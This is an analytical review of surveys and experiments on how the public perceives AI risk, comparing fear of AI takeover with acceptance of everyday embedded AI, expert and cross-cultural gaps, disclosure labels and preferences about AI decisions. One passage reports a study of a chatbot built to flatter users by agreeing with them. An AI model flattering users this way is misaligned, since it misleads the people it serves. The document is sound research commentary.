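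Participants in the German study also rated each statement's risk to society, but the researchers dropped these answers because they tracked personal risk so closely (a correlation of 0.93). Ratings that rise and fall together can still differ in level, as they do in the United States. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,519 adults, conducted for the University of Wisconsin–Madison from 7 to 16 October 2025. On a five-point scale, 48.6% chose one of the two highest answers for AI's risk to society, and 24.1% did so for the risk to themselves. By leaving out risk to society, the German study may therefore understate how dangerous people think AI is, above all for scenarios that threaten everyone.

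### How risk and benefit combine

A regression finds the weights with which some ratings best predict another. In a companion paper on the same participants, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, give the weights that best predict a statement's value from its risk and benefit:

value = 1.4 − (0.504 × risk) + (0.710 × benefit)

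Each extra point of risk lowers a statement's value by about 0.5 points, and each extra point of benefit raises it by about 0.7 points.

Self-driving cars are slightly above average in risk and among the most useful of the 71 futures. Risk and benefit nearly cancel, and people are close to indifferent. The predicted value is 1.4 − (0.504 × 36.1) + (0.710 × 22.3) = 1.4 − 18.2 + 15.8 = −1.0, and the actual value was 3.6.

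Participants rated loss of human control as high in risk (57.2) and not useful (−23.8). The equation therefore gives 1.4 − (0.504 × 57.2) + (0.710 × −23.8) = 1.4 − 28.8 − 16.9 = −44.3, and the actual value was −45.8. If participants had rated uncontrollable AI as useful as self-driving cars and left their risk rating unchanged, the equation would give −11.6.

These weights help explain why people like an AI helper so much better than uncontrollable AI. The equation puts the two 65 points apart in value. The difference in risk accounts for about 28 of those points (54.9 × 0.504) and the difference in benefit for about 38 (53.2 × 0.710), with the extra point due to rounding. By this estimate, more than half of the gap comes from the helper being useful, so fear of takeover alone doesn't explain it.

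That split assumes that people judge risk and benefit separately, which may not be true. Statements rated as riskier tended to be rated as less beneficial (a correlation of −0.52), as the affect heuristic predicts. Gabbiadini et al. (2024) likewise found that perceived social risk and social value are opposed dimensions in how people see AI. In the German survey, unlike the 1978 study, the same people judged both, so a single feeling could affect both ratings. If dread of uncontrollable AI also makes people call it useless, some of those 38 points are due to dread.

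The negative correlation could also come from the choice of statements. A list that mixes obviously good outcomes ("improves our health") with obviously bad ones will produce such a correlation even if nobody's feelings carry over between their judgments of risk and benefit. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found that participants who saw more risk in AI overall saw less benefit (a correlation of −0.64). That pattern is harder to attribute to the list because each person rated a random selection of statements.

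Likelihood was not part of the regression, but the researchers checked it separately and found almost no relation between how likely a statement seemed and its value (0.05) or its risk (0.15). For example, participants thought self-driving cars and criminal misuse were about equally likely but valued them 70 points apart. They also leaned towards expecting AI to escape human control within ten years (18.1), yet rated it no worse than its risk and benefit would predict. This helps explain why the American polls got such different totals for likelihood and for concern. Comparing statements doesn't show whether one person would become more worried if convinced that takeover was near. However, participants who thought the statements more likely overall did see somewhat more risk in them (0.21).

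The regression accounts for 96% of the differences in value between statements. This is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging over some 230 people removes most personal disagreement, and because asking whether something is useful is close to asking whether it is good (the two ratings have a correlation of 0.90). The model still accounts for 82% of the variance in how much individual participants value AI. It does not explain why some people see more risk than others. Age, gender and two measures of people's readiness for technology and AI together explained only 6% of that variance.

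### AI researchers and people in China

To compare the public with specialists, Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 AI researchers and got usable answers from 119. Most were from Germany, 93 were men, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. Eleven reported only basic knowledge of AI, so the label "expert" overstates what some of them knew. About 25 experts rated each statement, so only large differences are worth considering.

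| In 10 years, AI … | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts | Value: public | Value: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 | −24.2 | 57.2 | 43.9 | −45.8 | −50.8 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | 42.3 | 30.7 | −43.4 | −80.8 |
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 39.4 | 87.4 | 2.3 | −34.5 | 17.6 | 59.8 |
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 90.5 | 68.4 | 77.8 | −66.1 | −92.1 |
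| prefers certain groups of people | 13.0 | 66.7 | 38.2 | 62.3 | −32.5 | −59.4 |

Experts saw less risk than the public on average (19.3 compared with 34.7). They were less worried about takeover, which they thought unlikely, but more worried about criminal misuse and discrimination, which they thought almost certain. They were also far more negative than the public about AI destroying humanity, assuming it happened, although the paper's discussion states the opposite.

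These ratings suggest that the contrast between takeover and everyday AI does not come from knowing little about the technology. The public rated the risk of loss of control 55 points above that of the AI helper, and the experts rated it 78 points above. The experts' gap was larger mostly because they rated the helper as so safe.

The paper also concludes that experts give risk less weight than the public does. When the researchers compared people with one another, benefit counted about three times as much as risk among experts and twice as much among the public. But when they compared statements, both groups gave risk almost the same weight (0.483 for experts and 0.504 for the public), and the main difference was that experts gave benefit more weight. The evidence that experts see AI's benefits as larger is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give its risks less weight.

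*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used the same 71 statements to compare 52 people from Germany with 60 from China. The Chinese participants saw less risk than the Germans (3.5 compared with 18.4) and more benefit (21.5 compared with 7.1). They rated the futures in the statements as good overall (19.7), while the Germans rated them as bad (−11.9). The Chinese participants still gave risk and benefit nearly equal weight in their judgments (0.463 and 0.484), whereas the Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk.

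This comparison is only suggestive. The researchers recruited through their own social networks and reached mostly graduates in their twenties, so neither group represents its country. About a dozen people in each group rated each statement, and some results look like chance. The small German group gave AI that "increases social justice" a risk rating of 83.3, while the 1,100 Germans in the main survey gave it 28.3. Differences on single statements, including those about takeover, are too unreliable to interpret.

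### Generative AI next to phishing and malware

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) examined the qualities that might make AI seem risky, which the German surveys did not ask about when they measured how risky it seems. In April 2025 the researchers recruited 300 Italian workers through the online platform Prolific, about half of them from the IT sector. An Italian IT company that employs one of the researchers funded the study.

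The workers rated seven digital hazards, first for overall risk and then on nine seven-point scales. Five scales made up the dread score: how uncontrollable the harm is, how many people are exposed, how terrifying it is, how fatal, and how involuntary. The other four made up the unknown score: how delayed the effects are, how new the risk is, how little workers know about it, and how little experts know about it. Eight of the scales match those used in 1978. The ninth, the number of people exposed, replaces the 1978 scale from chronic to catastrophic. The researchers calculated each score by averaging its scales, without weighting them by factor loadings.

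| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of online credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI, which the questionnaire illustrated with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DALL·E, was easily the most unknown of the seven hazards. It ranked fourth on dread and sixth on overall risk. Its dread and unknown scores are both within about half a point of 4, the scale's midpoint, although Carbone and colleagues describe it as high on both dimensions. Its unknown score stands out because the workers knew the other six hazards so well.

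The workers dreaded generative AI about as much as phishing and understood it much less, yet they rated phishing more than two points riskier. Neither dread nor lack of understanding explains this gap. Usefulness might, since generative AI does work for people and phishing only harms them, but the researchers did not ask about benefits. Another possible explanation is that the workers were more familiar with real victims of phishing.

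Workers who dreaded generative AI more also thought it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, the highest for any of the seven hazards. How unknown they found it had almost no correlation with how risky they thought it was (−0.05). The researchers also sorted the workers into four groups by their patterns of ratings, and generative AI was the most unknown hazard in every group, even the one in which 78% worked in IT. These results agree with the 2013 replication, in which unfamiliarity alone did not make people afraid.

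### One list of 1,004 hazards

A much larger data set gives reason to doubt that dread and the unknown are separate dimensions. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) presents the Basel Risk Norms, for which 2,360 English speakers rated 1,004 hazards, from vaccination to nuclear energy, on the nine classic scales. Each person rated 20 hazards, so each hazard was rated by about 47 people. Another 1,506 people rated how risky the hazards were.

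As in earlier studies, two dimensions explained most of the variation, almost 80%. But the first accounted for nearly all of that, and the second explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth. The first dimension correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. It included dread and fatality, as expected, but newness and lack of knowledge were related to it at least as strongly as to the second dimension. The familiar chart with dread on one axis and the unknown on the other may therefore depend on the short lists of hazards that earlier researchers used.

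AI is one of the 1,004 hazards, but Hussain and colleagues analyse the list as a whole and do not discuss where AI falls on it. Its position would be of limited use here anyway, because the ratings ended on 10 October 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and participants saw only a short label. Nobody can tell whether they pictured a robot uprising or an everyday use such as film recommendations.

The nine scales predicted 82% of the variance in average perceived risk. Adding a statistical model of the words that people associate with each hazard raised the figure to 91%. Much of the improvement came from emotional associations and from how common or familiar a word is, neither of which the scales fully capture.

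### What remains inference

The usual explanation of the gap is that takeover is dreaded and unknown while everyday AI is neither. This is partly inference, because none of these studies rated both takeover and embedded AI on the full set of dread and unknown scales. Italian workers find chatbots unfamiliar but not especially dangerous. Germans find uncontrollable AI much riskier than an AI helper, but researchers have not measured how much of that difference comes from dread.

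An AI takeover would almost certainly score high on dread, because it is uncontrollable by definition, and one that killed people would also count as fatal and catastrophic. It would probably score high on the unknown scale too, because nobody has lived through one. It is harder to guess whether people would rate the harm as immediate or delayed.

The position of embedded AI is less certain. It would probably score low on dread, since few people think of something like a search summary as deadly. But people often don't notice it, did not choose it and cannot easily see its effects, which suggests a high score on the unknown. On Slovic's 1987 chart it might belong near caffeine and microwave ovens, some way from bicycles. The Italian result for generative AI fits that guess. If it is right, takeover and embedded AI differ mainly on dread and only a little on the unknown.

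### Objections that are not about danger

Dread and the unknown both describe how a hazard might hurt people. People may also object to a technology because building it seems wrong, even if it is safe. Sjöberg made a related point about risks that seem to tamper with nature, a factor the original scales did not cover.

In the Wisconsin survey, 59.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should never be crossed", and 18.9% disagreed. A larger share, 64.4%, expected AI to make it too difficult to tell what is human and what is not, but only 39.7% thought it would let people control nature in ways they shouldn't. Any moral objection to AI seems to concern the line between people and machines more than the natural world, which Sjöberg had in mind.

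Agreement fell sharply when Eom and colleagues asked about creating AI at all. Just 26.5% agreed that creating it is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and 49.5% disagreed. Since 59.4% expect AI to cross forbidden lines, at least 32.9% of Americans must expect this without thinking it wrong to create AI. They are more than half of those who expect the crossing, and they presumably object to particular uses, though the survey does not show which. Participants had read a description of AI that mentioned film recommendations and face recognition in photo apps as well as military programs.

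These answers do not yet establish a separate moral factor. A person might think that AI crosses a forbidden boundary because it could kill people, in which case the question measures dread. Some respondents may also have agreed because agreeing with a statement is easy, and 65.9% of the same sample agreed that AI would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits". The published results give totals for each question and do not test whether moral objection predicts opposition after accounting for perceived danger.

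The German ratings offer one indirect check. AI that "decides about our death" is as likely as any of the 71 statements to provoke a moral objection. Participants rated its risk at 50.5, lower than that of AI in hiring, but gave it the lowest benefit of all, −43.2, and nearly the lowest value, −51.4. The regression predicts a value of −54.7 from risk and benefit, so these two ratings alone can account for its unpopularity. However, people may have expressed their moral objection by rating the idea as useless, in which case the benefit rating would already include that objection. To find out, researchers would need to ask the boundary question alongside the nine scales for each use of AI and see whether the answers improve predictions of which uses people want to forbid.

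## Why AI inside ordinary products causes little alarm

The AI in a route planner or an online shop might cause little alarm for at least four reasons. People may not notice it, may find it immediately useful, may be used to it, or may have no practical way to refuse it. These explanations lead to different predictions. If people are calm because they don't notice the AI, telling them about it should worry them. If they are calm because they are used to it, the heaviest users should be the calmest. If they use it because they can't refuse it, they may not be calm.

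### Whether people notice the AI

Gallup and Telescope, an organisation that promotes responsible technology, surveyed nearly 4,000 US adults online from 26 November to 4 December 2024. Maese reports in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* that 36% said they had used an AI product in the past seven days, 50% said they had not and 14% were unsure. But in the same week, 99% had used at least one of six common types of product that contain AI, and 83% had used at least four.

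| Product containing AI | Used in the past week |
|---|---|
| Weather apps or websites | 87% |
| Streaming services | 83% |
| Online shopping | 82% |
| Social media | 81% |
| Navigation apps or websites | 81% |
| Voice assistants such as Alexa or Siri | 50% |

Half of the people who said they had not used AI that week had used five or six of these products. They make up a quarter of all American adults. Many people did not recognize even voice assistants as AI, although these are hard to mistake for ordinary software. Of those who said they had not used AI, 35% had used one.

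Gallup's conclusion that 64% of Americans don't realise they use AI is a little strong. Gallup included the 14% who were unsure and assumed that anyone who said no was mistaken. It defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", and someone who knows how a navigation app works could reasonably decide that calculating the shortest route doesn't qualify.

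People also recognize AI more readily when a question names a particular use. Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023), in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, asked Americans about six everyday uses of AI, including product recommendations based on earlier purchases. Many people knew about the common ones, though only three in ten identified all six. So a shopper may know that software picks the recommendations and still not think of it when asked about using AI.

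Americans most often associate AI with chatbots. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 US adults from its randomly recruited panel which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. According to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction such as *The Terminator*, 7% images and videos, and 3% search engines. Pew published every answer that at least 3% of people gave, and navigation, shopping and streaming were not among them. Few people are therefore likely to have a map app in mind when a pollster asks about "AI" without giving examples.

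However, people do notice some embedded AI. In the same survey, 36% said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, but only 24% used a chatbot daily, so at least 12% of adults must have been counting something other than daily chatbot use.

App reviews also suggest that users often don't comment on AI. Kraishan (2026), in *The AI Invisibility Effect*, collected 1.48 million reviews of 422 popular free apps from January 2024 to January 2025. Two hundred of the apps had AI features, and 23.7% of their reviews mentioned AI. The other reviewers may have known about the AI but not cared enough to mention it.

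Reviews that mentioned AI gave slightly lower ratings (3.42 stars compared with 3.59), and Kraishan concludes that recognising AI makes people judge an app more harshly. The evidence for this is weak, because people are more likely to mention a feature that annoys them. Kraishan also relies on a statistical reversal. Apps with AI averaged 0.59 stars less than the others, but 0.41 stars more after controlling for mentions of AI, review length and other factors. Controlling for mentions alone only narrowed the deficit to 0.48 stars, so most of the change must come from the other controls.

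### Named and unnamed risks

People can notice that a product uses AI without thinking about what could go wrong with it. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports a study of this in 139 people, conducted between November 2024 and February 2025. Most were computing or data science students at one private US university. Participants rated their concern about 12 named risks on a scale from 1 to 5. They then read descriptions of ten AI applications that did not mention these risks, and rated how risky each application seemed and how willing they would be to adopt it.

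| Named risk | Concern | Application with the risk unnamed | Perceived risk | Willingness to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data security | 3.98 | Smart-home assistant that learns its users' habits | 3.14 | 3.44 |
| Misinformation | 3.95 | Personalised news feed | 3.29 | 3.17 |
| Autonomous weapons | 3.81 | Drones that respond to threats automatically | 3.45 | 2.95 |
| Job displacement | 3.69 | Automation in manufacturing | 2.82 | 3.55 |
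| Psychological impacts | 3.63 | Assistant that manages tasks and routines | 2.38 | 3.83 |
| Bias | 3.37 | Platform that ranks job applicants | 3.10 | 3.31 |

The named risks averaged 3.70 and the ten applications 2.98, a difference of about 0.7 points. The difference was smallest for bias in hiring, where it was not statistically significant. Yu and colleagues also give 3.10 for the applications in their discussion, but the separate averages work out to 2.98.

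These participants knew that the applications used AI, and most had studied the technology. They had also rated the named risks a few minutes earlier. Overlooking the AI therefore can't explain why the smart-home assistant worried them less than "privacy". Perhaps a product description makes people think about what the product is for, and they think less about its dangers unless someone mentions them.

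But the two sets of questions don't differ only in whether they name a risk. Loss of privacy is a harm, while a smart-home assistant is a useful product that might cause it. Most people worry more about house fires than about toasters, even though they know toasters can start fires. A better test would describe the same assistant to two groups and name the risk to only one.

The participants' concern about "general AI risks" was 2.99, lower than for any specific risk on the list. YouGov similarly found that fewer people worried about "a technology" ending the human race than about nuclear weapons doing so. People seem to need a specific harm to worry about, and ordinary products rarely present one.

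### What people get from it

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 49% of US adults said they use chatbots and 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Another 10% weren't sure whether they read the summaries. The survey also found that 35% have a smart speaker and 18% have a doorbell with AI features. People use chatbots most often to search for information (42% of all adults), and 38% of employed adults use them for work.

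Pew asked whether chatbots help or hurt people in five areas. It published the answers as percentages of all adults, which look low because about half of adults never use a chatbot. Dividing them by 0.49, the share who do, gives approximate percentages of users.

| Effect of chatbots on users' … | Helps | Hurts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 61% | 10% | 29% |
| Being informed | 57% | 10% | 33% |
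| Creativity | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| Happiness | 16% | 10% | 73% |
| Relationships | 12% | 14% | 71% |

Most users feel that chatbots help them get things done and keep them informed, though few feel any effect on their happiness or relationships. People can see these practical benefits the same day, whereas many of the harms they expect from AI, such as job losses, lie in the future or fall on other people.

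Usefulness matters most in uses of AI that people choose for themselves. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 US adults from Prolific, a sample that matched the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each person judged 12 of 100 ways of using or treating AI. They ticked whether each was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or a threat to accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

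In the resulting equation, the acceptability of personal uses is 2.7 points higher if everyone sees a benefit than if nobody does, with the other judgments held constant. The same change in perceived risk lowers acceptability by only 1.0 point. For uses by organisations, risk has the larger estimated effect, lowering acceptability by 1.6 points, while benefit raises it by 1.1 points, which is not statistically different from zero.

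The same study suggests that moral objections to AI are partly separate from fear of danger. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6% of the variance in acceptability between the 100 items, and adding the three other qualities raised this to 91.4%. Everyday AI such as weather forecasting may therefore also cause little alarm because it doesn't seem dishonest or unnatural.

The affect heuristic, by which a useful product also seems safe, explains at most part of people's tolerance of everyday AI, because many users do see a risk. In Pew's survey, 71% of adults thought that increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and only 3% thought the opposite. Since 60% read AI search summaries, at least 31% of adults (71 + 60 − 100), or just over half of the readers, must do so while expecting AI to weaken their data security. They presumably keep reading because the summary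 is useful now and one more search hardly changes the risk.

If benefit matters this much, people who see no benefit in AI should avoid it, and many do. In Gottfried and colleagues' *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), 83% of non-users gave lack of interest as a reason, 79% concern about their personal information and 76% distrust of the answers. Pew offered only five reasons, none of them fear of a catastrophe, so the survey can't show how many people avoid chatbots for that reason. PC Gamer reports similar reasons from a survey by the market research firm Circana, published in February 2026. A third of consumers did not want AI on their devices. Of those, nearly two-thirds said their devices already did what they needed, and 59% cited privacy.

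An AI feature doesn't have to offer a large benefit if it comes free with something people already own. In a YouGov survey for the technology site ZDNET and Aberdeen Research, 71% of US adults said they would not pay extra for AI assistant features, according to EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns*.

### Whether use makes people calmer

People who have experienced a particular use of AI tend to find it more acceptable. Eriksson and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.34 between experience and acceptance for personal uses. This could mean that experience reassures people, or only that they try what they already accept. For uses by organisations, such as customer service without human staff, the correlation was still 0.21. Customers seldom choose these uses, so prior acceptance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

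This does not extend to AI in general. Young adults in the United States use chatbots far more than older people do, and they expect worse effects from AI. The figures below come from Gottfried and colleagues' *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026). The last two columns give the share who expect AI to have a negative impact over the next 20 years.

| Age | Use chatbots | Use them daily | Negative for society | Negative for them personally |
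|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 48% | 37% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 39% | 30% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 38% | 28% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 35% | 28% |

Young adults have also become more negative about AI as they have used it more. In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 55% in June 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a faster change, with the share of adults under 30 who said that AI does more harm than good rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

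Worry about work is a more plausible cause of young adults' pessimism than heavy chatbot use. Adults aged 30 to 49 use chatbots about as much as those under 30, yet they are nine points less likely to expect harm to society. In the Gallup-Telescope survey, 78% of adults under 30 expected AI to hurt Americans' opportunities to get good jobs, compared with 45% of those aged 65 and over. Young adults also have more doubts about how chatbots affect them. Among all adults under 30, 25% said that chatbots help their creativity and 20% said that they hurt it, while people over 30 were clearly more positive than negative.

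Comparing daily users with everyone else tests more directly whether using AI calms people. For the Rutgers survey, researchers questioned 5,154 US adults online from 5 July to 1 August 2026, using quotas instead of random selection. Among daily users, 48% were worried, compared with half of the whole sample. Daily users made up 27% of the sample, so about 51% of the others must have been worried. With a difference of only three points, any calming effect that shows up in this simple comparison is very small.

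Between late 2024 and summer 2026, the share of Americans who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, and the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. A Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 also found that use was rising while opinions of AI were getting worse.

Frequent use gives people a sense that they understand AI. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when judging whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample 48%, about what guessing would produce. If feeling well informed were enough to calm people, daily users should have been much less worried than they were.

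Knowing more about AI may make people more willing to use it without making them less afraid of it. *A double-edged impact of AI literacy* (Na, Liu and Yan, 2026) surveyed 441 consumers and found that those who scored higher on AI literacy were more willing to use AI for conversation. In its statistical model, most of this effect came through a stronger belief that AI does social good (an indirect effect of 0.32). The effect through perceived risk was tiny and reduced willingness (−0.03). The paper also cites experiments in which people who knew less about AI were keener on it because it seemed magical to them, so the link between knowledge and willingness may depend on the product.

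Familiarity could still make people comfortable with one product while they worry about AI in general. Someone who uses the same chatbot every morning learns what that chatbot does, but not what a more powerful system would do in ten years. Testing this would require following the same people over time and asking about both the product and AI in general, which none of these surveys did.

### Whether people can refuse

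Chatbots are fairly easy to refuse, and 51% of American adults never use one, but embedded AI is harder to avoid. In Pew's 2025 survey, 13% of people said they had a great deal or quite a bit of control over whether AI is used in their lives, while 57% said they had not too much or none, according to New Space Economy (2025). The share who wanted more control rose from 55% to 61% in a year.

Companies often turn AI features on without asking. Consumer Reports notes that recent updates to Apple's operating systems switched on Apple Intelligence, which summarises messages and notifications, by default. Owners can easily turn it off. Consumer Reports also covers similar settings from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Samsung in its guide, but warns that changing them won't remove AI entirely from people's lives. A helpline that answers with an AI voice has no such setting. The AI Now Institute, which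 campaigns on AI policy, argues that many consumers use AI mainly because they can't avoid it.

Some people do resist AI. In the United Kingdom, 42% of people deliberately limit how much AI they use, largely because of privacy and security concerns, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). In the YouGov survey for ZDNET, 31% of US adults said they would drop a product if they could not turn off its AI assistant. Fewer may actually do so, because giving up a phone or an email account takes effort.

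The pressure to use AI is clearer at work. In the 2026 Rutgers survey, 44% of employed Americans used AI for work, and 31% said their job requires it. If everyone whose job requires AI does use it, about seven in ten of those who use AI at work are required to. An earlier survey by the Rutgers researchers, in summer 2025, found that over a quarter of employed adults in New Jersey had jobs that required AI. The share was 44% among those with graduate degrees.

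Lack of choice explains why people keep using AI, but it is a poor explanation for their calm. In the psychometric studies, people tend to feel more dread about risks they didn't choose and can't control, so those who feel stuck with AI should be more uneasy about it. The growing wish for control suggests that many are, and their apparent acceptance may be partly resignation.

### Tolerance and consent

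People consent to something only if they know what they are accepting and can turn it down, whereas tolerating it requires only that they don't resist. The quarter of Americans who used at least five of the products in Gallup's survey during a week in which they thought they had used no AI were certainly tolerating it. But someone who checks the weather has agreed to see a forecast, and that doesn't show whether they approve of how a computer produced it. An employee who must use AI knows about it but can't easily decline. Kate Devlin, a professor at King's College London, argues that meaningful consent includes choosing when AI is applied and being able to opt out where it matters.

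Using AI without noticing it is equally poor evidence that people would object if they knew. Disclosure experiments provide better evidence, because researchers tell some participants that AI was involved and compare their reactions with those of other participants.

People usually trust a result somewhat less when they know AI helped produce it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants, in which participants placed less trust in people who disclosed that they had used AI, even when participants already suspected it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) points out that the loss of trust was smaller among participants with a positive view of AI.

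An AI label can affect people's trust separately from the quality of the work. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports a laboratory study that varied both the actual and the labeled source of health information. Participants trusted text from an AI model more than text from people (average scores of 3.85 and 3.62). Yet they trusted text labeled as AI less than text labeled as human (3.67 and 3.80), though only by about a tenth of a point.

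AI labels affect behaviour less consistently. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels that only identified a social media post as AI-made had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it. Detailed disclosures on news articles led readers to check sources more often, but reduced their trust and subscriptions. A systematic review of journalism research, *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, found only ten studies that covered disclosure, few of which separated its effect from that of the named author.

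All of this research concerns content such as articles, posts and health advice. It measures trust, which can fall without anyone becoming afraid. It also doesn't show how people would react to a notice about the AI in their map app. Still, the small effects make it unlikely that people are calm only because nobody has told them the products they use contain AI.

Warning people about a specific harm may affect them more than telling them that a product is AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three labels on a chatbot that flattered its users by agreeing with them. A plain statement that it was AI changed none of the participants' perceptions. Labels that warned of the flattery slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their inclination to return to it, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings did little to weaken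 the influence of its advice.

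## Why people use AI but do not want it to decide

People who keep using a chatbot after a warning may still refuse to let it choose whom a company hires. In the July 2026 quota survey by Rutgers, part of the National AI Opinion Monitor, 72% of US adults had used at least one major AI tool. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on any of these matters: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved at all.

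Many of the people who would not give AI the final say have used it themselves. Since 72% of adults had used an AI tool and more than 90% would not give AI the final say, at least 62% must be in both groups (72 + 90 − 100). By the same arithmetic, at least 17% had used an AI tool but wanted no AI even in the decision that drew the fewest objections.

Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, says that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things". She thinks people object to AI making unsupervised decisions that greatly affect someone's life. Many seem to object even when AI would only assist. In hiring, 34% would let AI assist without making the final decision, while at least 45% wanted no AI involved. For parole, only 26% would accept it as an assistant.

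Americans agree much more about disclosure. About three-quarters want employers to say when AI evaluates workers or applicants (76%), companies to say when it makes decisions about customers (76%) and schools to say when it evaluates students (77%). Fewer than 6% disagree with any of these. Rejected applicants can't object to the use of AI if they don't know about it, so people may want disclosure whether they would ban AI from hiring or only want a chance to appeal.

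Many patients also want AI's help but do not trust it to make decisions. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 64% of respondents favoured using AI in healthcare and 12% opposed it, but 50% thought that you could not trust a computer to make medical decisions. Nearly half (48%) wanted AI to check doctors' judgment, and 71% wanted the doctor to be responsible for decisions involving AI. According to a literature summary in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, patients are usually comfortable with AI as long as a physician supervises the final decision. Some people already go to AI for medical advice on their own, including 20% of respondents in a March 2026 US poll (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

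### Which tasks people would give to AI

CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks. YouGov interviewed 2,500 US adults for the poll from 16 to 19 March 2026. People were comfortable with AI doing impersonal or boring jobs such as proofreading and searching online. They were less comfortable with AI making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. Age made little difference, although young adults use chatbots far more than older people.

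These tasks differ in how much control AI gets and in how much harm a mistake can do, from a missed typo to a missed tumour that could kill someone. People can also check a tax return before they file it, so unease about AI doing taxes can't come only from losing the final decision.

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they perform as well as people. An influential 2015 paper found that people forgive AI errors less readily than human errors, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. The average reluctance is small, however. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 experimental results from 76,142 participants and found an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. If one random person judged the AI version of a service and another judged the human version, the person judging AI would be less favourable about 56%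 of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review of 163 studies, proposes that people prefer AI to a human only when they think that AI is more capable at the task and that the task doesn't require attention to the individual. Finding a route meets both conditions, while deciding on parole probably meets neither.

Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, adapted the psychometric paradigm to this question. In March 2025 they surveyed 923 adults in German-speaking Switzerland, using quotas for age and gender. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate 17 tasks on how objective each task was, how the work should be divided between humans (0) and AI (100), and how high the risk would be if something went wrong.

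| Task | Preferred AI involvement | Wanted no AI | Objectivity | Risk | Involvement predicted from objectivity and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 67 | 2% | 59 | 40 | 51 |
| Making a weather forecast | 62 | 4% | 63 | 41 | 54 |
| Programming software | 62 | 4% | 62 | 52 | 47 |
| Grading a school maths exam | 49 | 10% | 69 | 42 | 60 |
| Planning a financial investment | 48 | 7% | 53 | 63 | 29 |
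| Determining creditworthiness | 41 | 11% | 62 | 56 | 44 |
| Composing a song | 33 | 17% | 33 | 25 | 34 |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 33 | 13% | 65 | 72 | 36 |
| Driving a car | 28 | 21% | 60 | 71 | 31 |
| Selecting a job candidate | 26 | 18% | 52 | 53 | 35 |
| Delivering a court judgment | 22 | 24% | 63 | 71 | 35 |

The last column comes from a regression on the 17 task averages:

AI involvement = 14.8 + (1.06 × objectivity) − (0.66 × risk)

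People therefore wanted more AI in tasks that seemed objective and less in tasks where errors seemed dangerous. (The paper's abstract wrongly states that subjectivity increased the preferred involvement. Its table gives the weight for risk as −0.07, which must be a misprint because the confidence interval runs from −1.09 to −0.22. The −0.66 used here is the middle of that interval.)

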